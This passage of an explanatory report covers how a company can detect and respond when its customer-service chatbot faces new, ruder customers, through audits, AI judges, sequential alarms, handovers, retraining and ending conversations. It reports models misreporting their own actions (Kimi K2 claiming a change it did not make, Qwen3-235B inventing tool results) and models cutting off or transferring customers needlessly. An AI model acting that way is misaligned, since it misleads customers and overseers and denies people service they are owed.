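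A model trained to estimate its own accuracy still depends on familiar data. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) tested ten models on factual multiple-choice questions. After training, their stated confidence followed their true accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on more distant questions it followed how consistently they gave the same answer. This kind of confidence would miss an error that the bot makes every time, as would sampling several answers to the same message.

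*Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) found a similar weakness in separate confidence estimators, which learn what kinds of query are easy and fail when the queries change. The average log-probability of the tokens in an answer was much more reliable under such changes. But Memoli Buffa and Del Corro found a median error of 17 points when they used a threshold on average log-probability to estimate accuracy on whole sets of questions. A score can therefore help in choosing which answers to check even if it gives a poor estimate of how many are wrong.

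The preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. If new customers send harder messages, average confidence will therefore tend to fall less than accuracy does.

Some methods use agreement or consistency instead. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) measures how often pairs of fine-tuned models agree, which requires no labels. Plotting agreement on new data against agreement on old data gave nearly the same straight line as plotting accuracy did, so the line can be used to estimate accuracy on new data. On distorted CIFAR-10 photographs, these estimates had an average relative error of 4.7%, compared with 6.9% for average thresholded confidence and 11.5% for average confidence. These figures exclude distortions for which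 the agreement pattern was weak. Running several models on every message would also be expensive for a live service.

*Operadic consistency* (2026) predicted a language model's accuracy from a consistency score with an average error of 3 points. It first fitted the relationship between score and accuracy on eleven other models' answers to the same questions, which required knowing the correct answers. This could help a company that wants to replace its bot and already has labelled messages. A company with new customers has the opposite problem, because its model is the same and the messages are new.

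### Labelling a random sample

Checking a random sample of the bot's answers avoids all of these assumptions. Measuring an accuracy of 87.5% to within 3 points requires about 470 labels, by the same margin-of-error formula used for test conversations. At two minutes per message, the labeling would take one member of staff about 16 hours.

The sample has to be random. Suppose the company checks 470 of 10,000 messages and the bot is right on 87.5% of them. If staff picked the messages themselves, they could be certain only that overall accuracy is between 4% and 99%, because the other 9,530 answers could be all wrong or all right. Random selection makes the unchecked messages likely to resemble the checked ones. Staff therefore can't estimate accuracy by checking only conversations that ended in a complaint, or only low-confidence answers.

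Confidence can still help to organise the sample, as Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) show in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. They sort answers into groups by confidence, draw a random sample from each group and combine the results:

$$\hat\theta = \sum_j \pi_j\,\hat\theta_j,$$

where $\pi_j$ is the group's share of all answers and $\hat\theta_j$ is the accuracy of the answers checked in it. The estimate is unbiased however badly calibrated the confidence is. This matters because all eight models they tested on MMMU-Pro, a set of questions with images, were overconfident. The gap between confidence and accuracy was 10.1 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and as much as 59.6 points for another model.

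Choi and colleagues simulated thousands of audits of GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. With 200 labels, a plain random sample would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points. Grouping the answers by confidence and labeling each group in proportion to its size reduced the error only slightly, to 2.5 points. Giving every group the same number of labels raised it to 4.6 points, because too many labels went to small groups.

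The parcel company could instead group messages by whether they are abusive. If it divided 470 labels in proportion to each group's size, about 141 would go to abusive messages, and the margin of error on the bot's accuracy with those would be 7.6 points. If it used 223 labels for abusive messages and 247 for civil ones, that margin would fall to 6 points. The margin on overall accuracy would also fall, from 2.8 points to 2.6, because the bot's results vary more on abusive messages and extra labels there reduce the uncertainty more.

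The labels can be wrong. An auditor who reads only "Great, thanks a lot" will probably mark the case as correctly closed, so they need the whole conversation and preferably the parcel's delivery record.

### AI judges

Another language model could judge the answers far more cheaply, but the company would have to correct for the judge's mistakes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a correction that uses the same arithmetic as the refund example. If a judge accepts 95% of correct answers, 40% of wrong ones, and 88% of all answers, the bot's accuracy is $(88-40)/(95-40) = 87\%$.

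Staff have to label some answers to measure those two acceptance rates, and this can take more labels than auditing the bot directly. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro. Using a judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of 56 pairings, even under ideal conditions, and in none on MMMU-Pro. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, its verdicts were right 84% of the time, but using them would have taken four times as many human labels as a direct audit. The best pairing, GPT-5.5 judging Llama 3.1 8B, took about 31% fewer labels than a direct audit.

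High accuracy doesn't show that a judge is useful, because most of the bot's answers are right. A judge that accepted every answer the parcel bot gave on the complaints line would be correct 87.5% of the time but catch none of the errors.

A judge can be more useful as a supplement to human labels. In prediction-powered inference, the judge marks a large number of answers, and a smaller set marked by both the judge and staff is used to correct the result. Suppose the judge marks 8% of 10,000 answers wrong. In a random sample of 200, it marks 7% wrong and staff mark 12% wrong. The judge's rate in that sample is 5 points lower than the staff's, so the corrected error rate is $8+5=13\%$. The corrected rate is right on average for any judge, but the correction reduces the margin of error only if the judge's verdicts tend to match those of the staff.

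### Alarms that respond only to harm

An audit gives one estimate, but a company may want to check a few messages every day and hear about it when performance drops. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) designed a test for this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. It tracks the model's risk, which is its average loss on whatever measure the company chooses, such as its error rate. The test raises an alarm when

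$$L_t > U_0 + \epsilon_{\text{tol}}.$$

$U_0$ is an upper bound on the old risk, $L_t$ is a lower bound on the average risk in use up to time $t$, and $\epsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the increase the company will tolerate. $L_t$ stays valid however often the company checks it, as do the test martingales used to detect changes in the messages. The company can therefore limit the chance of ever getting a false alarm to, say, 5%. This guarantee holds for any kind of shift.

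With 10,000 held-out messages and an error rate of 5.5%, $U_0$ is about 6%. If the company tolerates an increase of 3 points, the alarm sounds when $L_t$ passes 9%. A rise in abuse from 2% to 4% would increase the error rate to only 6%, so it should not trigger the alarm. On the complaints line, where the error rate is 12.5%, the lower bound must come within 3.5 points of the true rate to trigger the alarm. An ordinary margin of error would be that small after about 340 checked messages, but a margin that allows for continuous checking is wider, so the alarm would take longer.

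Because the test uses the average risk since monitoring began, a long period of low risk before a change delays detection. If staff have checked 1,000 messages with an error rate of 5.5% and the rate then jumps to 12.5%, the average takes another 1,000 checked messages to reach 9%. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time step, which shortens the delay but weakens the guarantee, as with the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure.

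*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the labels with a second model that predicts the first model's errors. This can be easier than the original task. For example, the second model might only need to recognise abuse to predict the parcel bot's errors, without working out what the customer wants. The test takes the share of inputs that the second model marks as likely errors and subtracts the share of false marks measured on old data.

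To limit false alarms, the test assumes that false marks don't become more common in use. A complaints line full of rude but clear messages could break this assumption, since the second model might mark them all even if the bot answered most correctly. The second model would also have little to learn from, because the 1,000 held-out messages include only about six abusive ones that the parcel bot gets wrong.

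In experiments on tables of data such as house prices and credit applications, the method detected 83% of the harmful shifts that researchers had created. It detected 48% of those that occurred naturally between US states and years in census data. Only 2% of its alarms on the census data were false, so the company could take an alarm seriously but should not be reassured by the lack of one. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents another label-free monitor, based on disagreement between models, and tests it on images and healthcare data.

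*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that combines a few true labels with many machine judgements. At each step, the test received one true label and 15 unlabelled cases. In an image experiment, the error rate passed the limit at step 600, and the test raised an alarm at about step 760. A test using only labels raised an alarm at about step 800, and a test using no labels never did.

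In another experiment, a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, started receiving harder questions at step 200, and its average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The combined test raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for labels alone. With GPT-4.1 as the judge and a better setting for how much to rely on it, the alarm came at step 450. The judge saved 30 to 80 of the 530 labels, which is useful but doesn't replace the audit. The main experiments allowed a false alarm probability of up to 25%, and a company that wanted 5% would wait longer for an alarm.

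### Watching costly errors separately

An average can hide an increase in the errors that matter most. One test of *DriftGuard*, the monitor for toxicity filters, applied a filter trained on older online news comments to newer ones.

| Quantity | Change or distance | Alarm threshold | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| General language | 0.0775 | 0.30 | No |
| Share of comments attacking an identity group | +3.3 points | 0.5 points | Yes |
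| Filter's average uncertainty (entropy) | +0.0065 | 0.03 | No |
| Filter's average toxicity probability | −0.0007 | 0.03 | No |
| Share of comments that were toxic but missed | +1.2 points | 0.5 points | Yes |

The filter missed more toxic comments, but its uncertainty and its toxicity scores barely changed, so a company monitoring only those outputs would have had no warning.

The two alarms depended on information that a live service often lacks. The count of missed comments used the true labels, so it was an audit, and the count of identity attacks used annotations supplied with the dataset. The researchers also set the thresholds by hand. In a second test, on hate speech that people had written to fool classifiers, the general language score was 0.28, just under its threshold of 0.30. A slightly lower threshold would have caught that shift, but not the one in the first test.

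For the parcel company, the equivalent of a missed toxic comment might be a refund paid to the wrong person or an unresolved complaint closed as resolved. The company can weight errors by harm in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, which accepts any loss with a fixed maximum. A wrong refund could count as 1 and a wrong tracking answer as 0.1. Rare errors also need their own sample, because 470 random messages may include only a few refunds. If the bot pays 40 refunds a day, staff could check every one and take a random sample of everything else.

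## Responding when the customers have changed

Suppose an audit confirms that the parcel company's bot makes more mistakes with its new customers. The company can have the bot confirm before it acts, hand some conversations to staff, restrict what the bot may do, rewrite messages before the bot reads them, retrain the bot, or withdraw it. The early options take hours or days, while retraining usually takes weeks. Withdrawing the bot is also quick, but it comes last because it disrupts the service most. Many companies will need a fast measure to limit the harm while they prepare a slower one.

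### Asking the customer to confirm

The quickest change is to have the bot confirm what the customer wants before it acts. Before issuing a refund, it writes "You'd like a refund of £18 for order 4471. Is that right?" and waits for the answer. This suits actions that are expensive or hard to undo. It can also catch errors that no detector of unusual text can find. For example, a sarcastic "Great, thanks a lot" looks the same as a sincere one, but if the bot asks "Shall I close your case?", a customer whose parcel is still missing will probably object.

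Suppose customers catch 80% of the bot's wrong proposals. If the bot asked everyone on the complaints line to confirm its proposal, its errors would fall from 1,250 to 250 per 10,000 messages, but 8,750 customers would have to answer an unnecessary question.

The 80% may be too optimistic. When 451 people played customers in τ-bench, they believed the bot had succeeded in most of the conversations that the database check counted as failures. Customers can also check only what they see. When Kimi K2 told a sceptical customer that it had moved a booking to economy, it had sent "business" to the booking tool. The company's software should therefore fill in the question from the tool call, not from the bot's description of it.

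Extra questions also take time, and impatient customers object to delays. It makes sense to ask once, and only before issuing a refund, changing an address or closing a case.

### Handing conversations to staff

Handing over suits messages that the bot often gets wrong and a person would get right. Take the complaints line again, with the detector that catches 80% of abusive messages and wrongly flags 5% of civil ones. If staff take every flagged message, they receive 27.5% of traffic. Of every 10,000 messages, the bot keeps 6,650 civil and 600 abusive ones, and its accuracy on them is

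$$\frac{0.95\times 6{,}650+0.70\times 600}{7{,}250}=92.9\%,$$

up from 87.5%. If staff make no mistakes, customers as a whole get the right answer 94.9% of the time.

This assumes that flagged and unflagged messages of each kind are equally hard, which may not be true. A detector that reacts to insults will catch "Where is order 4471, you useless machine" but miss "still nothing, typical", which is harder to answer. If the bot is right on only 50% of the abusive messages that the detector misses, its accuracy after the handover is 91.3%.

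Handovers to staff also increase when the customers change. With 1,000 messages a day and 2% abuse, the detector sends staff 65 messages. With 30% abuse, it sends them 275. At five minutes each, that is 23 hours of work, which takes three people instead of one. If the company has planned for 65, a queue forms, and customers who were already angry have to wait.

If staff handled the whole complaints line, 30% of the messages they receive would be abusive. After the handover, 87% are, because the bot handles nearly all the civil ones. Staff as a group receive less abuse than before (2,400 abusive messages for every 10,000 sent to the line, instead of 3,000), but far fewer people share it, so each of them gets much more. The company could mix ordinary work into the queue, rotate people through it, and show them a summary of the request before the full conversation.

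The company could also hand customers over to staff for being vague rather than for being abusive. In the invented test results, the parcel bot succeeded with 84% of customers who were abusive but clear and only 60% of those who were civil but vague. If the company could identify each type perfectly, handing over everyone abusive would send staff 30% of customers and leave the bot with a success rate of 81%. Handing over everyone vague would send staff 25% of customers and leave the bot with a success rate of 86%, and only 40% of the customers reaching staff would be abusive.

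Letting the bot decide whether to transfer a customer is risky, because models transfer difficult customers too readily. Shim and colleagues counted transfers in 240 conversations of each type.

| Model | Cooperative | Wants an unavailable service | Impatient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 17 | 58 | 87 |
| GLM-4.5 | 16 | 39 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 27 | 78 | 75 |

Every model transferred impatient customers about three to five times as often as cooperative ones, although the tasks were the same. Telling a bot to transfer less might not be safe. On the eight τ-bench tasks where transferring is correct, five models succeeded with cooperative customers between 56% and 94% of the time, so some already had trouble with cases that needed a person. A separate rule for when to transfer, based on measured error rates for each kind of message, would be easier to check and adjust.

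### Restricting what the bot may do

If a few of the bot's actions cause most of the harm, the company can remove those and keep the rest. The bot could still track parcels and answer questions, but staff would approve refunds above £20. At 40 refunds a day, this would take staff little time. Such a restriction works even when nobody knows which customers the bot misunderstands.

It also leaves the bot unable to fulfill some ordinary requests. In the experiments with difficult customers, requests for unavailable services lowered most models' success rates, and some models made things up. Shim and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B invented tool-call results 0.33 times per MultiWOZ conversation with cooperative customers and 1.13 times when customers asked for something unavailable. A parcel bot without a refund tool might tell a customer that the refund is on its way. GPT-4.1-mini didn't invent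 results in these tests, but it transferred more than three times as many customers with unavailable requests as cooperative ones.

A company can reduce both problems by replacing the refund tool instead of removing it. The new tool would put the request in a queue for staff and return a reference number, so the bot could truthfully tell the customer that the request had been submitted.

### Rewriting messages before the bot reads them

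If the bot learned from polite customers and the company can't or doesn't want to retrain it, another language model could make each new message polite before the bot reads it. Only one of the three studies of retraining and rewriting tested this directly, and the rewriting made results slightly worse.

*Mind the Gap*, the Amazon study of how customers write to chatbots and to staff, tested whether rewriting customers' messages to resemble the training data would help an intent model. The model was trained on 13,000 opening messages to human agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1,357 messages to chatbots for grammar, politeness and vocabulary, and rewrote any with a score of 2 or lower out of 5 to match a style drawn at random from the training data. Accuracy was 1.9% lower, in relative terms, than with the original messages. If the original accuracy was 80%, that is about 20 more errors across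 the test. The difference could be chance, but there is no sign of a benefit. The researchers suggest that rewriting removed small cues to what the customer wanted.

The courtesy-word example shows why a polite rewrite may fail even if it preserves the meaning. That classifier was right about only half of the blunt customers' messages. If a rewriter adds courtesy words at random, they appear as often in complaints as in tracking requests. The classifier still relies on them, so its accuracy stays at 50%. The rewritten messages resemble the training data, but their courtesy words are unrelated to intent.

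Sarcasm is a worse case, since a rewriter could turn "Great, thanks a lot" into a sincere thank-you. If a message is vague, the rewriter could also add a request the customer never made. A company that wants to try rewriting should keep the original message for staff and use labelled messages to compare the bot's answers with and without rewriting.

### Retraining on rude conversations

Retraining is the only option on the list that can improve how the bot itself handles the new customers. It suits a change that is likely to last, and it needs examples with correct answers. Three studies tried it, with mixed results.

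Hu and colleagues had too few rude conversations to train on, so they generated more. They fine-tuned a language model, T5, on pairs of original and rude messages from their collection, then used it to make customers' messages in the rest of MultiWOZ rude. They trained all six booking systems on the original and rude versions together. The table compares the systems' performance on rude conversations before and after this training.

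| System | Combined score | Success rate | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuGPT | 77.7 → 78.8 | 51.3% → 48.7% | 15.9 → 17.5 |
| LABES | 78.4 → 80.2 | 53.0% → 49.6% | 16.8 → 19.3 |
| DAMD | 78.7 → 80.3 | 52.5% → 50.3% | 16.0 → 19.3 |
| UBAR | 83.7 → 84.1 | 61.7% → 61.0% | 12.4 → 13.5 |
| MinTL | 80.1 → 83.3 | 54.9% → 51.2% | 17.4 → 21.3 |
| PPTOD | 78.4 → 85.2 | 52.3% → 48.4% | 16.7 → 23.6 |

Every combined score rose even though every success rate fell. The whole gain came from BLEU, which measures only the wording of the replies. A company that looked only at the combined score would conclude that PPTOD had recovered nearly half the performance it lost when customers were rude, although it was completing fewer tasks by the automatic measure.

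Human evaluators were a little more positive. They judged that UBAR's success rate on 50 rude conversations rose from 70% to 72% and PPTOD's from 64% to 68%, gains of one and two conversations. Four of the six retrained systems also booked the taxi for the customer who had written "From the hotel. Where else?", which none had done before retraining. Training on rude examples seems to have improved some replies without reliably helping the systems complete the task.

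Shim and colleagues got a clearer benefit. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on conversations in which GPT-4.1-mini had succeeded with simulated customers. In the "even mix", 40% of the training conversations were with cooperative customers and 15% with each of the four difficult types. A second mix raised the share with customers who send unfinished messages to 30% and cut the other three difficult types to 10% each.

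| Success rate with | Cooperative only | Even mix | Extra unfinished messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative customers | 91.6% | 93.5% | 91.6% |
| Unavailable services | 61.2% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Digressive customers | 83.1% | 87.4% | 85.7% |
| Impatient customers | 85.1% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Unfinished messages | 73.0% | 78.4% | 82.3% |
| Average | 78.8% | 86.9% | 86.6% |

All three versions learned from 1,308 conversations, so the gain came from variety, not extra data. The even mix did not harm service to cooperative customers. Adding more unfinished messages improved results for customers who send them, but slightly worsened results for some other types. Shim and colleagues recommend equal shares of each type by default, and a larger share for any type whose service must meet a minimum standard. The main limitation is that the same simulator produced the training and test customers,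 so the gain would probably be smaller with real customers.

The Amazon researchers tested whether training data should imitate the new customers. They had Claude rewrite all 13,000 training messages twice, once in a blunt style with poor grammar and once in a formal, polite style. An intent model trained only on the blunt messages was 2.6% less accurate on messages to chatbots than one trained on the originals, even though people write more bluntly to chatbots. Training only on the formal messages lowered accuracy by 1.8%. Training on the originals and both sets of rewrites raised it by 2.9%.

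### Why variety beat imitation

The mixed set in *Mind the Gap* did best even though its messages were more polite on average than the originals, and so less like those of a typical chatbot customer. Its advantage must come from something other than matching the average style.

One likely reason is that the model learned from the same request in several styles, always with the same label, which makes style a poor clue to intent. In the courtesy-word example, suppose the company adds two copies of every message, one without courtesy words and one with them. Courtesy words then appear in 65% of tracking requests and 38% of complaints, instead of 95% and 15%. Messages with "where" and no courtesy word now make up 21% of tracking requests and 18.5% of complaints, so the classifier's answer for them changes from "complaint" to "track parcel". Overall, it now decides entirely by "where". It is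 right 65% of the time with both groups, up from 50% for the blunt customers but down from 90% for the old ones. A real model can use the rest of the message and shouldn't lose as much accuracy, but it could still do worse with the old customers than before.

Imitating new customers in a single blunt style covers only some of them, because they don't all write alike. A rewriter can also remove detail along with the politeness. In the study's example, a request for help finding good flight and hotel options for Paris became "paris next month. flights hotels?"

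The comparison is somewhat unfair to imitation, though, because the mixed set was three times as large as the others and the blunt set contained no genuine messages. A better test would have added only the blunt rewrites to the originals. Shim and colleagues kept the amount of data constant, so their experiment is stronger evidence for variety. For the parcel company, both results suggest adding real chats from the complaints line to the old training data rather than replacing it.

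### Withdrawing the bot

Withdrawing a bot makes sense when it is causing serious harm that the company can't confine to a few actions or customers. DPD switched off the AI part of its chat in 2024 after the bot swore. If tests on a fixed set of old messages show that the model, not the customers, has changed, restoring the previous version may be enough.

Withdrawing the bot completely means staff have to answer every message. At five minutes per message, 1,000 messages a day would keep ten or eleven people busy, even though the bot would have answered most of those messages correctly. If the company doesn't have enough staff, some messages will go unanswered. A partial withdrawal is often better. The parcel company could take the bot off its complaints line and keep it on the ordinary one, where it is still right 94.5% of the time.

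### Ending abusive conversations

A company could also have its bot end conversations with abusive customers. The best-known feature of this kind was introduced mainly as a precaution in case models have welfare that matters. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) announced that two Anthropic models could end conversations in the company's consumer chat product. The models are supposed to do so only after several failed attempts to redirect the user, or when the user asks, and not when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The user can start a new chat immediately.

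In October 2026, Anthropic went further and added a rule against repeated, needless abuse of its models to its usage policy. *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) reports that the rule exempts everyday frustration and criticism, and that Anthropic enforces it mainly by ending the chat. The rule took effect on 12 November, according to *Anthropic zakazuje šikanu svého chatbota Claude* (Kurfürst, 2026).

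A similar rule would be much harsher on a complaints line. Someone who loses a chat with a general assistant can open another, but a customer with a missing parcel may have no other way to get it back. If the parcel company ended every conversation its detector flagged, the bot would answer 92.9% of the remaining messages correctly, the same as with a handover. But only 67% of all messages would get a correct answer, compared with 87.5% if the company did nothing. The company would also turn away 350 civil customers per 10,000 messages, and if the detector is biased against a dialect, speakers of that dialect would be overrepresented among them.

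Many of the abusive customers would have valid complaints, and the bot's own mistakes would have provoked some of them. Banning customers after one insult could also eventually exclude a lot of ordinary people, more than the rate of abuse suggests. *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that a third of American chatbot users have sworn at or insulted a chatbot, whereas only 0.9% of the Claude.ai conversations in the study from spring 2026 were rude. Both figures can be true. If each conversation has a 0.9% chance of being rude, someone who has 45 of them has a 33% chance of being rude at least once.

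Models also don't reliably end the right conversations. In *AI Can Hang Up Now, It Still Takes the Abuse*, Mehta (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a tool for ending chats, with instructions based on Anthropic's published rules, and ran scripted conversations of five to eight turns.

| User's behaviour | Conversations ended |
|---|---|
| Asks the model to end the chat | 12 of 12 |
| Keeps pushing for harmful content | 8 of 16 |
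| Rude but focused on a task | 2 of 12 |
| Escalating insults | 0 of 16 |
| In distress | 0 of 8 |

The model never ended a conversation over a stream of insults, but it ended two with people who were rude while trying to get something done. The numbers are too small to show that such people are more likely to be cut off, but those two are the customers a company should most want to keep. Other models have the opposite problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended half of its conversations in the July 2026 test of repeated abuse, without any special tool.

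Correcting a bot's mistake can also prompt it to end the conversation, if it has that option. Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, let three open models leave real conversations that other models had begun. After correcting for false alarms and for the effect of continuing another model's replies, they estimate that models would leave between 0.06% and 7% of real conversations, depending on the model and the method. Qwen2.5-7B sometimes left after a user correctly pointed out an error, apparently because it had lost confidence in its ability to give accurate information. On a complaints line, the same behavior would cut off customers who had correctly reported a mistake.

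Ensign and colleagues also describe an earlier case, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was instructed to stop responding when it was in confrontation, stress or tension with the user. Users complained that it ended conversations too often. Most conversations on a complaints line would trigger the same instruction.

It would be safer for the parcel company's bot to keep working on the request, ignore insults, and give one clear warning if the abuse continues. After that, it could pass the case to staff or move it to email. It should end a chat only for something like sustained sexual harassment, and even then it should leave the complaint open and give the customer a reference number and another way to reach the company. A threat of legal action is not abuse and should go to staff. Someone should also read a sample of the conversations the bot ended every week, because customers cut off by mistake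 can't report it in the chat.

### Checking the fix on old and new customers

A change that helps a bot serve new customers can make it serve old ones worse, and published tests don't always check for this. Hu and colleagues, for example, report how their retrained systems did with rude customers but not with polite ones. The parcel company should keep two sets of labelled messages out of training, one from old customers and one from new, and run the old and new versions of the bot on both. If it trains on rewritten messages, each message and its rewrites must all go in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, the test will include requests the bot has already learned.

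Because both versions answer the same messages, only those where one is right and the other wrong matter for the comparison. If the new version repairs $b$ errors and introduces $c$, McNemar's test uses

$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

Suppose that on 500 abusive messages the new version fixes 80 errors and introduces 30, raising accuracy from 70% to 80% ($z$ = 4.8). On 1,000 civil messages it fixes 10 errors and introduces 30, lowering accuracy from 95% to 93% ($z$ = −3.2). Both changes are statistically significant.

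Whether to release this version depends on who will use it. If a share $a$ of messages is abusive, overall accuracy changes by $10a-2(1-a)$ points, so it rises when $a$ is above about 17%. Accuracy would rise from 87.5% to 89.1% on the complaints line but fall from 94.5% to 92.7% on the original line. The company could use the new version for complaints and keep the old one for everyone else.

Retraining also changes the scores that other safeguards rely on. A threshold that flagged 5% of civil messages with the old model may flag 1% or 20% with the new one, so the company has to set its detector's thresholds again and recheck calibration for each group. Monitors of the bot's outputs need a new reference period, or they will flag the change of model as a change in the customers.

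The last check is on live traffic, where comparing accuracy before and after the fix can mislead. An alarm is more likely in an unusually bad week, and the next week will often be better whatever the company does. The depot may also have caught up with its deliveries, so customers are calmer. To separate the fix from these effects, the company can randomly assign customers to the old or new version over the same few weeks, then have staff label a random sample of conversations from each. With 1,000 labels per version and accuracy near 88%, the margin of error on the difference is about 3 percentage points. Staff should count handed-over and abandoned conversations separately, since a bot's measured accuracy can rise simply because the customers who are hardest to help are handed over or give up.
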